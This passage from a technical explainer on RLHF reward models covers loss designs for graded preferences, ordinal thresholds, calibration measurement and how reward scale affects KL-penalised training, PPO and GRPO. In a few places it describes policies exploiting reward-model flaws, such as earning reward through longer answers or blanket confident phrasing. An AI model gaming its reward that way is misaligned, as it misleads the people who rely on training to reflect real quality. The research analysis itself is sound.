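Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for its four grades, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". With a margin of 3, a correct gap of 3 has a loss of 0.693, the same as a gap of zero under the standard loss. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the margin sets no upper limit. With a margin, the Bradley-Terry formula also no longer converts the gap into the correct agreement rate. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 over a pair and all of them call their favourite "slightly better", which has a margin of 1. The loss is then lowest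 at a gap of 1.43, which the formula would convert into 81% agreement instead of 70%.

Multiplying the loss by the grade doesn't change the shape of the curve, so a unanimous pair still has no finite best gap. Wang and colleagues, who introduced this scaled loss, compare it with the margin loss on a pair labelled "much better" that the model ranks correctly, but by only 1 point. The margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. They worry that such a high margin loss could lead training away from a correct prediction. That could only happen indirectly, through the shared weights, because the margin loss pushes this pair's gap in the right direction. When the model ranks the same pair wrongly by 3 points, the scaled loss is the higher of the two, at 9.15 compared with 6.00.

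Soft labels do limit the gap between scores. The developer assigns each grade a probability, for instance 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 from the strongest grade to the weakest, and trains on it as if it were an agreement rate. The score gaps that minimize the loss are then 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. However, this method confuses the strength of a preference with how many people share it. Everyone might agree that one summary is slightly better because it has one fewer typo, but a soft label of 0.75 would mark the pair as disputed.

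### Learning where each grade begins

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers choose all these margins, multipliers and probabilities by hand, with no model of how annotators pick a grade. They propose ordinal regression instead, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the range of possible score gaps into one interval per grade and learns the boundaries between intervals, called thresholds, together with the reward model.

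Suppose the thresholds are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with mirror images at −0.5, −1.5 and −3. A gap between 1.5 and 3 corresponds to "better", a gap above 3 to "much better", and a gap between −0.5 and 0.5 to no preference. Annotators are noisy, so the model gives each grade a probability. If the gap is s, the probability of a grade whose interval runs from a to b is

σ(b − s) − σ(a − s).

For a gap of 2, this gives 35% for "better", 27% for "much better" and 20% for "slightly better". The remaining 18% covers ties and preferences for the other response. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's grade.

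With these thresholds fixed, the loss for a pair labelled "better" is lowest at a gap of 2.25, the middle of its interval. A wider gap would make "much better" more likely and raise the loss. But the thresholds are not fixed, and Afsharrad and colleagues prove that the scores therefore grow without limit again. If every training pair's gap lies in the correct interval, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by any factor above one moves each gap further from its nearest boundary and lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero as the factor grows, so no finite solution is optimal.

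Their remedy adds a penalty equal to λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. They tested it on a reward model built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and trained on HelpSteer3. With λ = 0, the thresholds grew throughout training, the scores of chosen responses kept rising, and those of rejected responses kept falling. The scores diverged even more on held-out data. With λ = 1, the thresholds settled within the first 100,000 steps. With λ = 0.1, they moved in sudden jumps between stable periods before settling. On held-out pairs, both penalties kept the average scores of chosen responses between about 0 and 2 and those of rejected responses between about −1 and −2. Ordinary weight decay on the network's weights did not help.

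Afsharrad and colleagues overstate the penalty's effect on the end grades when they write that it guarantees a finite solution. A pair labelled "much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss keeps falling as its score gap widens, even if the thresholds don't move. A network flexible enough to widen only those gaps would still have no finite optimum. The stable curves show that this didn't happen in their runs.

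The researchers trained two Llama models on HelpSteer2, one with the standard Bradley-Terry loss and one with learned thresholds, then examined the RewardBench pairs that each model ranked incorrectly.

| | Standard Bradley-Terry | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked wrongly | 433 | 282 |
| Average wrong-way gap | 3.83 | 0.50 |
| Largest wrong-way gap | about 20 | about 2.5 |

A gap of 20 implies odds of about 485 million to one in favour of the response that should have lost. The fall from 433 errors to 282 is a real improvement in ranking. Much of the fall in the size of the errors may only be a change of units, because the penalty holds the threshold model's scores within a few points. Dividing every score from the standard model by eight would cut its average wrong-way gap to 0.48 without changing any ranking. It would be fairer to compare each model's wrong-way gaps with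 its typical correct gaps.

The length of training may matter too. Afsharrad and colleagues ran up to eight passes over the data and chose the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, which allows the scores to keep growing. Wang and colleagues had found that even a second pass harmed Bradley-Terry models on the same collection of responses.

### Adding thresholds to a finished model

If score gaps and human grades differed only in their units, a developer could train an ordinary reward model and work out afterwards which gaps correspond to which grades. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this by freezing three trained reward models, fitting thresholds to their score gaps, and predicting which of seven grades, including no preference, humans had given each of 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs.

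| Reward model | Exact grade | Within one grade | Average error in grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Margin loss, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Thresholds learned during training | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

Joint training was clearly better, but the three models with thresholds fitted afterwards did suspiciously poorly. In HelpSteer2-Preference, about 22% of pairs average out to no preference and another 33% to "slightly better" in either direction. If the 448 pairs have a similar mix, always answering "no preference" would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one grade about 55% of the time, which is better than all three of those models.

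A likely explanation is that Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds to score gaps on the same pairs that had trained the reward models. Gaps on training pairs tend to be inflated, for the reasons given above, so thresholds fitted to them would be too far apart for new pairs. The margin model got 29.2% of grades exactly right on its training pairs and 16.1% on new ones. Fitting the thresholds on pairs not used to train the reward model would be a stronger test of whether joint training is necessary.

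Even the joint model missed the exact grade on 70% of the HelpSteer2 pairs. It did better on HelpSteer3 validation data, where it predicted about 55% of grades exactly and 85% within one grade. The exact grades also seem to matter little for ranking. When Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved every training label up or down by one grade, average RewardBench accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. This noise never reverses a preference, because "slightly better" can become a tie or "better" but can't become a preference for the other response. When they replaced half of the labels with random ones, accuracy fell to 75.7%.

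The benchmark results are mixed. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two datasets and tested them on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The version with symmetric thresholds had the best average in seven of the twelve combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. It did worse than soft labels on RewardBench when Zephyr was trained on HelpSteer2, scoring 76.8% against 80.7%. They used one random seed throughout, so some of these differences could be chance.

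### Training on ratings

Regression on absolute ratings removes the incentive for scores to grow without limit, because the loss penalizes a score above the rating as much as one equally far below it. If several ratings of a response differ, the best score is their average. The model could still give an unfamiliar response a 6 on a scale that ends at 4, but no training example rewards a score that high.

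The scores of such a model are easy to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that they usually stay between 0 and 4 and keep the meaning of the rating scale, on which 4 is perfectly helpful and 0 is not helpful. A developer can therefore discard every response that scores below 3, which isn't safe with Bradley-Terry scores. Accuracy on RewardBench was similar, at 93.0% for the model trained on helpfulness ratings and 92.7% for the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch. However, the rating model's loss doesn't compare responses, so a one-point difference in score doesn't correspond to any particular probability that people prefer one response to the other. The model also can't learn the preferences that annotators express between responses with equal ratings.

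Wang and colleagues got their best result, 93.7%, by training on ratings first and then on comparisons with the scaled loss. The reverse order gave 92.2%, worse than ratings alone. They attribute the poor result of the reverse order to the mismatch in range, because a Bradley-Terry model may begin the second stage with a score of −30 for a response rated 3, which is a squared error of 1,089. Training on ratings and then on comparisons with a standard Bradley-Terry loss gave 92.7%, slightly below the rating model it started from.

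Joint training avoids the change of scale. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attach two output layers to one network. One learns from comparisons, and the other predicts ratings for qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The layers share hidden states, so training either one improves the other. In best-of-n tests on prompts unlike the training data, averaging the scores of two separate models did worse than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, because the rating model was weak. Zhang and colleagues attribute this weakness to a shortage of data, because people produce good ratings too slowly and ratings from language models are often poor. The jointly trained network did better than both the averaged scores and the ordinary model, even when only its comparison score was used. That score still comes from a Bradley-Terry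 loss and has no ceiling.

### Probabilities over a fixed set of grades

A reward model can also be built with a ceiling. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one that gives each response a probability for every grade on a fixed scale. It needs no new output layer, because a language model already assigns probabilities to the tokens that name the grades.

A model that assigns a probability to each grade can be trained on comparisons alone. Suppose the scale has three grades, and the model gives the chosen response probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50% for grades 1, 2 and 3, and the rejected response 50%, 30% and 20%. The chosen response gets the higher grade if it is a 2 and the rejected response is a 1, or if it is a 3 and the rejected response is a 1 or a 2. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 55%, and training raises it.

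Training still favours separating the two responses, because moving some of the chosen response's probability from grade 2 to grade 3 helps whenever the rejected response might be a 2. The paper shows that this pushes chosen responses towards the top grade and rejected ones towards the bottom. An average grade can't leave the scale, so the scores stay bounded, but they may bunch at the ends, where the model has little room to distinguish a good response from an excellent one. The numbers inside the network that produce the probabilities are still unbounded, because a probability reaches 100% only in the limit.

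To give the grades an absolute meaning, the developers add labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for some responses and train the model to keep its probabilities in the matching part of the scale. For the 32-billion-parameter version, this raised the average over three benchmarks from 68.5% to 68.9% but lowered RewardBench accuracy from 91.3% to 88.9%. A 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model from DeepSeek averaged 64.3% on the same three benchmarks, but it scored 68.3% on PPE-P, against 63.9% for the grade model without the extra labels. The two models were built on different language models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of bounding the scores.

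## Calibration: when a score gap predicts how often people agree

A reward model is calibrated if people agree with it as often as its score gaps predict. Take every pair in a test set with a gap near 2. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the higher-scored response an 88% chance of winning, so people should prefer it in about 88% of those pairs. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) writes the condition as

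E[Y | q] = q,

where q is the predicted probability that A wins, and Y is 1 if the person picks A and 0 otherwise. The left side is the share of people who pick A, averaged over all the pairs with the same prediction q. The answer therefore depends on which people and which pairs the test includes.

Accuracy measures only how often people prefer the higher-scored response. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, but for a pair whose gap was 1, it raises the predicted chance that people prefer the higher-scored response from 73% to 99.995%. A model that gives every response the same score is useless, but it can still be calibrated. It predicts 50% for every pair, which is correct when the responses in each pair are in random order.

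A reward model can be well calibrated even if its scores are widely spread. If a test set pairs correct sums with wrong ones, people almost always agree on which is better, so gaps of 5 or more are appropriate. Gaps that large between similar jokes would be far too confident.

"Calibration" has other meanings in this field. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) use "reward calibration" for work on the confidence that a language model states in its own answers. They added a high confidence rating to one copy of each response and a low rating to another, then scored both with the reward model ArmoRM. It scored the high-confidence copy higher in 2,884 of 2,973 cases for good responses and in 2,598 of 2,972 for bad ones. That bias could teach a language model to express high confidence in every answer. But if annotators favor confident answers just as much, the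 reward model's score gaps could still be perfectly calibrated in this section's sense. *InfAlign* (2024) uses the word for a score that equals the response's rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt.

### Measuring the error

To check calibration, researchers sort held-out pairs into bins by the probability that the model gives to the higher-scored response, then count how often people preferred that response. A reliability diagram plots the observed share against the predicted one. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 pairs, with 250 at each of four gaps:

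| Score gap | Predicted agreement | Observed agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 56% | 6 points |
| 1 | 73% | 62% | 11 points |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 15 points |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 10 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the pairs:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |predicted_b − observed_b|.

Here n_b is the number of pairs in bin b and N is the total. The four bins hold equal numbers of pairs, so the error is (6 + 11 + 15 + 10) / 4, or 10.5%. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) uses the usual ten bins of equal width from 0 to 1.

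Some datasets always list the preferred item in the same position, as *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) does. Researchers then have to reorder each pair by score before binning, because if they plotted the predicted probability of the preferred item, every bin would show 100% agreement.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that the error also depends on the choice of bins. It depends on the amount of data too. In a bin of 25 pairs with a true agreement rate of 70%, the observed rate will typically be off by about 9 points by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated model has some measured error on a small test set.

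### Dividing every gap by one number

The model in the table is overconfident in a very regular way. At each gap, people agree as often as the formula predicts for half that gap. Temperature scaling corrects this with a single divisor T:

P(A preferred to B) = σ[(r_A − r_B) / T].

With T = 2, the four predictions become 56%, 62%, 73% and 88%, and the calibration error falls to zero. Dividing the gaps by a positive number doesn't change their signs, so every ranking stays the same and accuracy stays at 70%. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest average loss on held-out labels. Training pairs are unsuitable because training tends to inflate their gaps.

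Platt scaling is a similar method that fits two numbers, a and b, and predicts σ(a · gap + b). For preferences, adding b makes the prediction depend on the order of the responses. If b is 0.5 and two responses have equal scores, the formula gives the first one a 62% chance of winning, and swapping their order gives the other one 62%. This makes sense only if people favour whichever response they read first.

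Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed this kind of correction because of how they made their labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* studies what happens when a policy optimises an imperfect reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called it the gold model. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels.

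The labels came from a hard threshold, so the response with the higher gold score always won. If the gold model scores A just 0.2 above B, its own formula gives A a 55% chance of being preferred, but the label records a plain win, as it would for a gap of 5. A proxy that learns these labels well will therefore give wider gaps than the gold model's probabilities justify.

After the experiments, Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, which made different models easier to compare but left every gap unchanged. They then rescaled the proxy models' scores to minimise the loss on a validation set of soft labels taken from the gold model's probabilities. If a proxy gave a gap of 3 wherever the gold model gave 1, its scores would be divided by 3.

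This rescaling has no effect on best-of-n. Gao and colleagues thought it would also have made little difference to their reinforcement learning, because the Adam optimiser largely cancels out the size of the loss. Most of their runs had no KL penalty, so rescaling the reward could not change its weight relative to a penalty. They had also tried drawing each label at random from the gold model's probabilities, so that A would win 55% of the time, but the results were noisier.

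The rescaled proxies match the confidence of another reward model. Whether they match people depends on how well calibrated the gold model was.

### Anthropic's test with crowdworkers

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic tested calibration against human choices in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers chatted with language models and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. For a second dataset, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The researchers held back 35% of the comparisons for the calibration test and plotted how accurately the reward model predicted the workers' choices against the gap between its scores for the two responses.

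A reward model trained and tested only on helpfulness followed the Bradley-Terry curve very closely. One trained on both datasets was slightly under-confident, meaning people agreed with it a little more often than its score gaps predicted. The models made only one pass over the data, which helps keep the gaps from growing too wide.

Bai and colleagues kept a comparison in the test set only if the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference. People probably agree less often about the pairs this removed, so the helpfulness model might look overconfident on an unfiltered sample. Its predictions also apply specifically to these crowdworkers, with whom Anthropic's own researchers agreed only about 63% of the time.

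Bai and colleagues report that calibration got worse at higher scores, which they attribute to a shortage of training data there. Accuracy also fell when they looked only at pairs in which both responses scored highly. This drop is limited evidence of poor calibration, because two high-scoring responses usually have a small score gap, and a calibrated model should be right less often when the gap is small.

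### Measurements from 2026

More recent measurements mostly use benchmark answers instead of human votes. Thies and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry reward models listed on the leaderboard of *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark in which most prompts have one correct response and three incorrect ones. They converted the four scores into probabilities with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two options. It divides each response's strength, e^r, by the sum of all four strengths, so scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 become 76%, 10%, 10% and 4%. If a reward model is calibrated, the responses it gives a 76% chance of being correct are correct 76% of the time.

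Better-calibrated models tended to rank higher on the leaderboard. The correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic responses, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because quality varies more gradually in safety and relevance, while a single slip can ruin a mathematical answer. Their appendix prints the Plackett-Luce formula without the exponentials, and that version would give negative probabilities for some sets of scores. This is probably a misprint, but the results would mean little if the code had the same error.

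We should expect some correlation between calibration and rank. The benchmark always has a correct answer, so a model that picks it nearly every time with very wide gaps has both high accuracy and low calibration error. But correct answers aren't always popular. If 60% of people prefer a charming but false response, a reward model calibrated to people should give that response a 60% chance of being preferred, and that prediction would count against the model on this benchmark.

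RewardBench 2 also has a subset, which Thies and colleagues left out, of prompts with several correct responses. Part of the score on this subset depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect responses is wider than the spread among the correct ones. This tests the relative sizes of gaps, so multiplying every score by ten would not change the result.

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on real conversations with chatbots. An AI model labelled each response by reading the user's next message and judging how satisfied the user was. The reward model's scores run from 1 to 4. On the normal-difficulty part of RM-Bench, another test set of chosen and rejected responses, they measured a calibration error of 2.76% for their model and 8.81% for ArmoRM.

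WildReward fitted Platt scaling on half of the test set and measured a calibration error of 2.76% on the other half. That figure applies to the rescaled predictions, so a developer couldn't expect the same error from putting the model's raw score gaps into the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula converts a gap of 0.2 into a 55% probability, but the model was right on 87% of the pairs with gaps above 0.2. The raw gaps are still useful for finding doubtful cases. About half of the pairs had gaps above 0.2, and accuracy on the full set was only 77% to 78%, depending on model size, so the model was less accurate on the remaining pairs. A developer could send those to human reviewers.

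*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports the largest difference, for its models that assign a probability to each grade from 1 to 9. To measure calibration on RewardBench, the researchers grouped the grades into "bad", "normal" and "good" and compared the predictions with labels that GPT-4o and people verified.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 69.56% | 26.72% |
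| Grade model trained on comparisons | 81.04% | 10.62% |
| Grade model also trained on quality labels | 90.90% | 5.18% |

The researchers list the baseline as Qwen-2.5-32B, the general language model from which they built the other two. The fall from 26.72% to 5.18% is good evidence that their training helps, but it doesn't show that grade models are better calibrated than Bradley-Terry models. The test also suits the best model, which learned from labels with the same three categories.

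RewardBench's labels are a poor guide to how often people agree. *RewardBench* (2024) pairs each verified better answer with a worse one, and a good reward model is supposed to choose the better one every time. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that some of the chat labels were based on the reputation of the language model that wrote the response. RewardBench's developers took one response from a model with a high win rate and one from a model with a low win rate, labelled the first as better, and checked the ranking by hand. One of these prompts asks how a climber feels on reaching the summit of Everest. The "better" response begins by explaining that an AI has no emotions, while the "worse" one plays the climber as asked. A reward model that predicts 80% of people will prefer the "worse" response is probably close to the truth, but the benchmark would count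 that prediction as a confident error.

PPE-P would be a more suitable test, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) built it from the preferences of a diverse group of people. WildReward and the grade models were both tested on it for accuracy, but their calibration was measured on other data.

### When the largest gaps are wrong

A reward model can be calibrated on average and still be badly wrong where its score gaps are widest. Suppose half of the pairs have a gap of 0.5 and people agree with the model on 72% of them, while the other half have a gap of 4 and people agree on 88%. The average prediction and the average agreement are both 80%, but the predictions are about 10 points too low for the small gaps and 10 points too high for the large ones. Binning the pairs by gap reveals the problem, but temperature scaling can't fix it because it rescales every gap by the same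 factor, and here the small gaps need to be almost doubled and the large ones halved.

A low calibration error can hide overconfidence at large gaps if those gaps are rare. Suppose 900 pairs have a gap near 1 and are perfectly calibrated, while 100 pairs have a gap of 9 and people agree with the model on only 90 of them. The calibration error is just 1%. The training loss shows the problem more clearly, because each disagreement at a gap of 9 adds about 9 to the total. The average loss on those 100 pairs is 0.90, which is worse than the 0.693 the model would get by giving both responses in each pair the same score.

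Converting gaps to probabilities also makes differences among very large gaps hard to see. With ten equal probability bins, every gap above 2.2 falls in the top one. Skywork's gaps of about 9 and 23 on the apples problem would both fall in that bin, even though they differ by 14 points in the raw scores an optimiser receives.

If A scores 2 points higher than B and B scores 2 points higher than C, the gap between A and C must be 4, which predicts that people will prefer A to C 98% of the time. Bai and colleagues point out that this prediction can be too high even when both gaps of 2 are well calibrated, and they expect the true gap between A and C to be less than 4.

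Anthropic's researchers also tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It ranked 86% of the pairs correctly but was confidently wrong on three. In the worst case, someone asked how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admitted that it didn't know and suggested a web search. The other response was a fluent explanation that put the total number of electors at 270 instead of 538. The reward model scored the second response much higher. This example may have been unusually hard because the researchers wrote it themselves, while the model had learned only from text written by language models.

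### When a trained policy writes the responses

Calibration can also fail when the responses change. A score gap of 0.85 predicts 70% agreement. Suppose that in half the pairs with this gap, the reward model scores one response higher mainly because it is long, and people agree 60% of the time. In the other half, it scores one response higher for better reasons, and people agree 80% of the time. Average agreement is 70%, so the model is calibrated at this gap. But if a policy learns to earn reward by writing longer answers, more of its pairs will come from the first group, and agreement will drift towards 60%. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* makes a similar argument about AI models that supply preference labels. A judge can be calibrated on one set of pairs and still give misleading labels to a reward model trained on a different set.

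LeVine and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar text on an open reward model. They tested the model on human comparisons of English summaries, then translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompt | Summary | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
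| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries did far more harm than translating the prompts. In a second experiment, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. When they changed a few words in each summary, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the model became overconfident. When they changed most of the words, confidence fell sharply too, and calibration was better than on the intact summaries.

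A policy in training writes fluent text that is only slightly unusual, so the lightly damaged summaries are the closer comparison. They may still understate the danger, because LeVine and colleagues damaged words at random, whereas a policy's training favours responses that the reward model overrates.

Anthropic tried to keep its reward models calibrated by updating them as the policy changed. About once a week, Bai and colleagues collected new comparisons of responses from their latest policies, added them to the data, and trained new reward models and policies. In a test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred the policy whose reward model was trained partly on these newer comparisons.

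Even so, the final reward model's scores predicted much more improvement in the policy trained on it than people saw. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of the policy from different stages of training, and converted both their choices and the reward model's scores into Elo points, with each point of score worth about 174 Elo points. Much of the gap arose because, during training, the policy added one response to a conversation that other models had written, while in the test the models being compared wrote every turn. When the researchers scored the test conversations, the predictions came closer to the crowdworkers' choices.

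## Which training methods are affected by the size of the score

Rescaling a reward model's scores, as temperature scaling does, changes the resulting language model under some training methods but not others. A developer can add an amount C(x) to every score for prompt x, multiply all the scores by a positive number, or apply another increasing function, such as cubing, which keeps the scores in order but changes the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

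| Use of the score | Shift | Multiply by 10 | Bend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Optimal policy under a KL penalty | No effect | Same as dividing β by 10 | Changes the policy |
| PPO | Temporary effect, until the critic learns the shift | Weakens the KL penalty and enlarges the critic's errors | Changes the policy |
| GRPO, with the KL penalty outside the advantage | No effect | No effect | Changes the policy |
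| Ranking by a sum of reward models, when one of them changes | No effect | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking |

In best-of-n, scores of 1, 2 and 3 select the same response as 10, 20 and 30, or 1, 8 and 27. The odds implied by Skywork's two models on the apples problem differ by a factor of about a million, yet either model would select the correct answer. But if a developer pools the responses to many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring tenth as training examples, each prompt's offset affects how many of its responses are kept.

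### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the size of the gaps matters, and the optimal policy shows exactly how. For a single prompt, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. Since r(y) equals β · log e^(r(y)/β), both terms fit inside one logarithm:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β))].

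The quantities π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. The best policy is therefore π*, which gives each response a probability equal to its reference probability times e^(r/β), divided by Z, where r is the response's score. Adding an offset C(x) to every score for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z by e^(C(x)/β), so the offset cancels. The scores appear only as r/β, so doubling them has the same effect as halving β.

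For two responses, Z cancels as well:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

With β = 1, a gap of 5 multiplies the relative odds of A by e^5, or about 148, which is also the Bradley-Terry formula's odds that people prefer A. With β = 0.1, the same gap multiplies the relative odds by e^50, or about 5 × 10^21. At this setting, even if only 70% of people prefer A and the reward model is calibrated, the optimal policy multiplies A's relative odds by about 4,800.

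A value of β therefore means little without the scale of the scores. Skywork's smaller model scores the two answers in the apples example about 2.5 times as far apart as the larger model does, so training with the smaller model would require a β about 2.5 times as large to have the same effect on that pair.

Applying a nonlinear increasing function to the scores can change which response is most likely under the optimal policy. Suppose the reference policy produces A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and β is 1. If B scores 1 point higher, the optimal policy still produces A 77% of the time. If the function widens that gap to 3 points, the optimal policy produces B 69% of the time.

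In practice, training can stop well short of the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal policy's reward on a sentiment task and found that their trained policies earned far less after two million sampled continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

The penalty can also be so weak that the scale hardly affects the optimum. Bai and colleagues used β = 0.001, at which a score gap of 0.01 multiplies the relative odds by about 22,000. The KL divergence in their runs was typically below 100, so the penalty took less than 0.1 points from the average reward, and they suspected they could have left it out.

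### How large rewards affect PPO

PPO uses the same penalised reward, but the policy learns from advantages, which measure how far the reward exceeds the critic's prediction. The critic learns by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the penalised rewards. Multiplying every score by ten makes the critic's errors about ten times larger and its loss about a hundred times larger. This is a particular problem if the policy and the critic share weights, because the critic's loss can then outweigh the policy's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* kept the two networks separate so that the critic's updates could not damage the policy early in training.

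Some versions of PPO also limit how far the critic's prediction can move from its old value. In an example from Lambert, the limit is 0.2. A critic that is wrong by 2 points needs roughly ten batches to correct the error, and one that is wrong by 20 needs about a hundred. Until the critic catches up, the advantages are misleading. Training begins with this kind of error if a developer rescales the rewards but starts the critic as a copy of the unscaled reward model.

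A shift in the scores causes a similar temporary problem. If every score rises by 10, every response at first scores above the critic's estimate, so PPO makes all the sampled responses more likely. Once the critic has learned the shift, the advantages return to normal. The critic takes the prompt as input, so it can learn a different offset for each prompt. A simpler algorithm that subtracts the average score of the whole batch can't correct for these differences, so it keeps reinforcing even the worst responses to prompts with high offsets.

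Larger advantages also produce larger gradients for the policy. The Adam optimiser mostly cancels a constant increase, because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. PPO also limits the change in each token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, a token that has become 20% more likely contributes no further gradient in that batch, however high the reward was. Neither mechanism restores the balance between the score and the KL penalty. If a response has a score of 2 and a KL penalty of 1, multiplying the score by ten raises it to 20 but leaves the penalty at 1.

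### Normalising, clipping and whitening

Developers can control the scale by whitening, which subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. Whitening the scores before subtracting the KL penalty gives β a consistent meaning. Whitening the advantages afterwards steadies the size of the updates but doesn't correct the ratio of the score to the KL penalty, because it divides both by the same number.

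Whitening doesn't limit extreme scores. If 99 of 100 scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the last is 50 points above their average, the standard deviation of the batch is about 5. Whitening then shrinks the differences between the 99 ordinary scores to about a fifth of their size, but the outlier is still almost 10 standard deviations above the mean. Clipping does limit extreme scores, but it loses the order of those above the cap. For example, a cap of 5 makes scores of 6 and 14 equal.

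The early papers handled scale in different ways. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* centred its rescaled rewards on zero, since the labels don't determine their absolute level. It also averaged several reward models after normalising each one separately. Ziegler and colleagues set the mean to 0 and the variance to 1 on the reference policy's responses. This mattered because they retrained the reward model up to 19 times during a run, and each retraining could otherwise have changed the effective strength of the penalty. In some runs they also adjusted β automatically, by up to 2% per update, to reach a chosen KL divergence. Under that rule, multiplying the scores by ten would eventually lead to a β ten times as large and much the same policy.

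*Learning to summarize from human feedback* shifted its scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero, which leaves the gaps between scores and their balance with the KL penalty unchanged. For *Llama 2*, Meta converted its sigmoid outputs back into logits and whitened them before applying the penalty. Lambert notes that open-source RLHF libraries vary widely, with options including scaling rewards to between 0 and 1, whitening rewards and whitening advantages. He adds that most current implementations keep the KL coefficient β fixed, so a value copied from another project may give a much stronger or weaker penalty.

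The effect of any fixed reward that a developer combines with the scores also depends on the scores' scale and average. Ziegler and colleagues gave a reward of −1 to continuations that had no full stop where one was required. If their normalised scores followed a normal distribution, this was lower than the scores of about 84% of the reference policy's responses. If the scores had been ten times as large, −1 would have been lower than only about 54% of them. If every score had instead been 3 points lower, a continuation that broke the rule would have received a higher reward than about 98% of the reference policy's responses.

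### What GRPO's division removes

For each prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, which removes the offset, and divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for prompt P | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 2.03 |
| Advantages for prompt P | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| Scores for prompt Q | −10 | −3 | 4 | 11 |
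| Advantages for prompt Q | −1.34 | −0.45 | 0.45 | 1.34 |

The advantages are identical for prompts P and Q, so GRPO updates the policy equally strongly in both cases. Yet the reward model's scores imply only a 50.7% chance that people prefer the best response to the worst for prompt P, and odds of 1.3 billion to one for prompt Q. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but a typical value of 0.0001 changes the advantages for prompt P by only about 1%.

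The division also limits the advantage to at most the square root of G − 1 in a group of G responses, which is 1.73 for four responses. If the scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the top response has an advantage of 1.34. Raising its score to 30 increases its advantage only to 1.73, but it also changes the other responses' advantages. The advantage of the response that scored 2 falls from 0.45 to −0.50, so training now makes that response less likely, even though its score and rank are the same.

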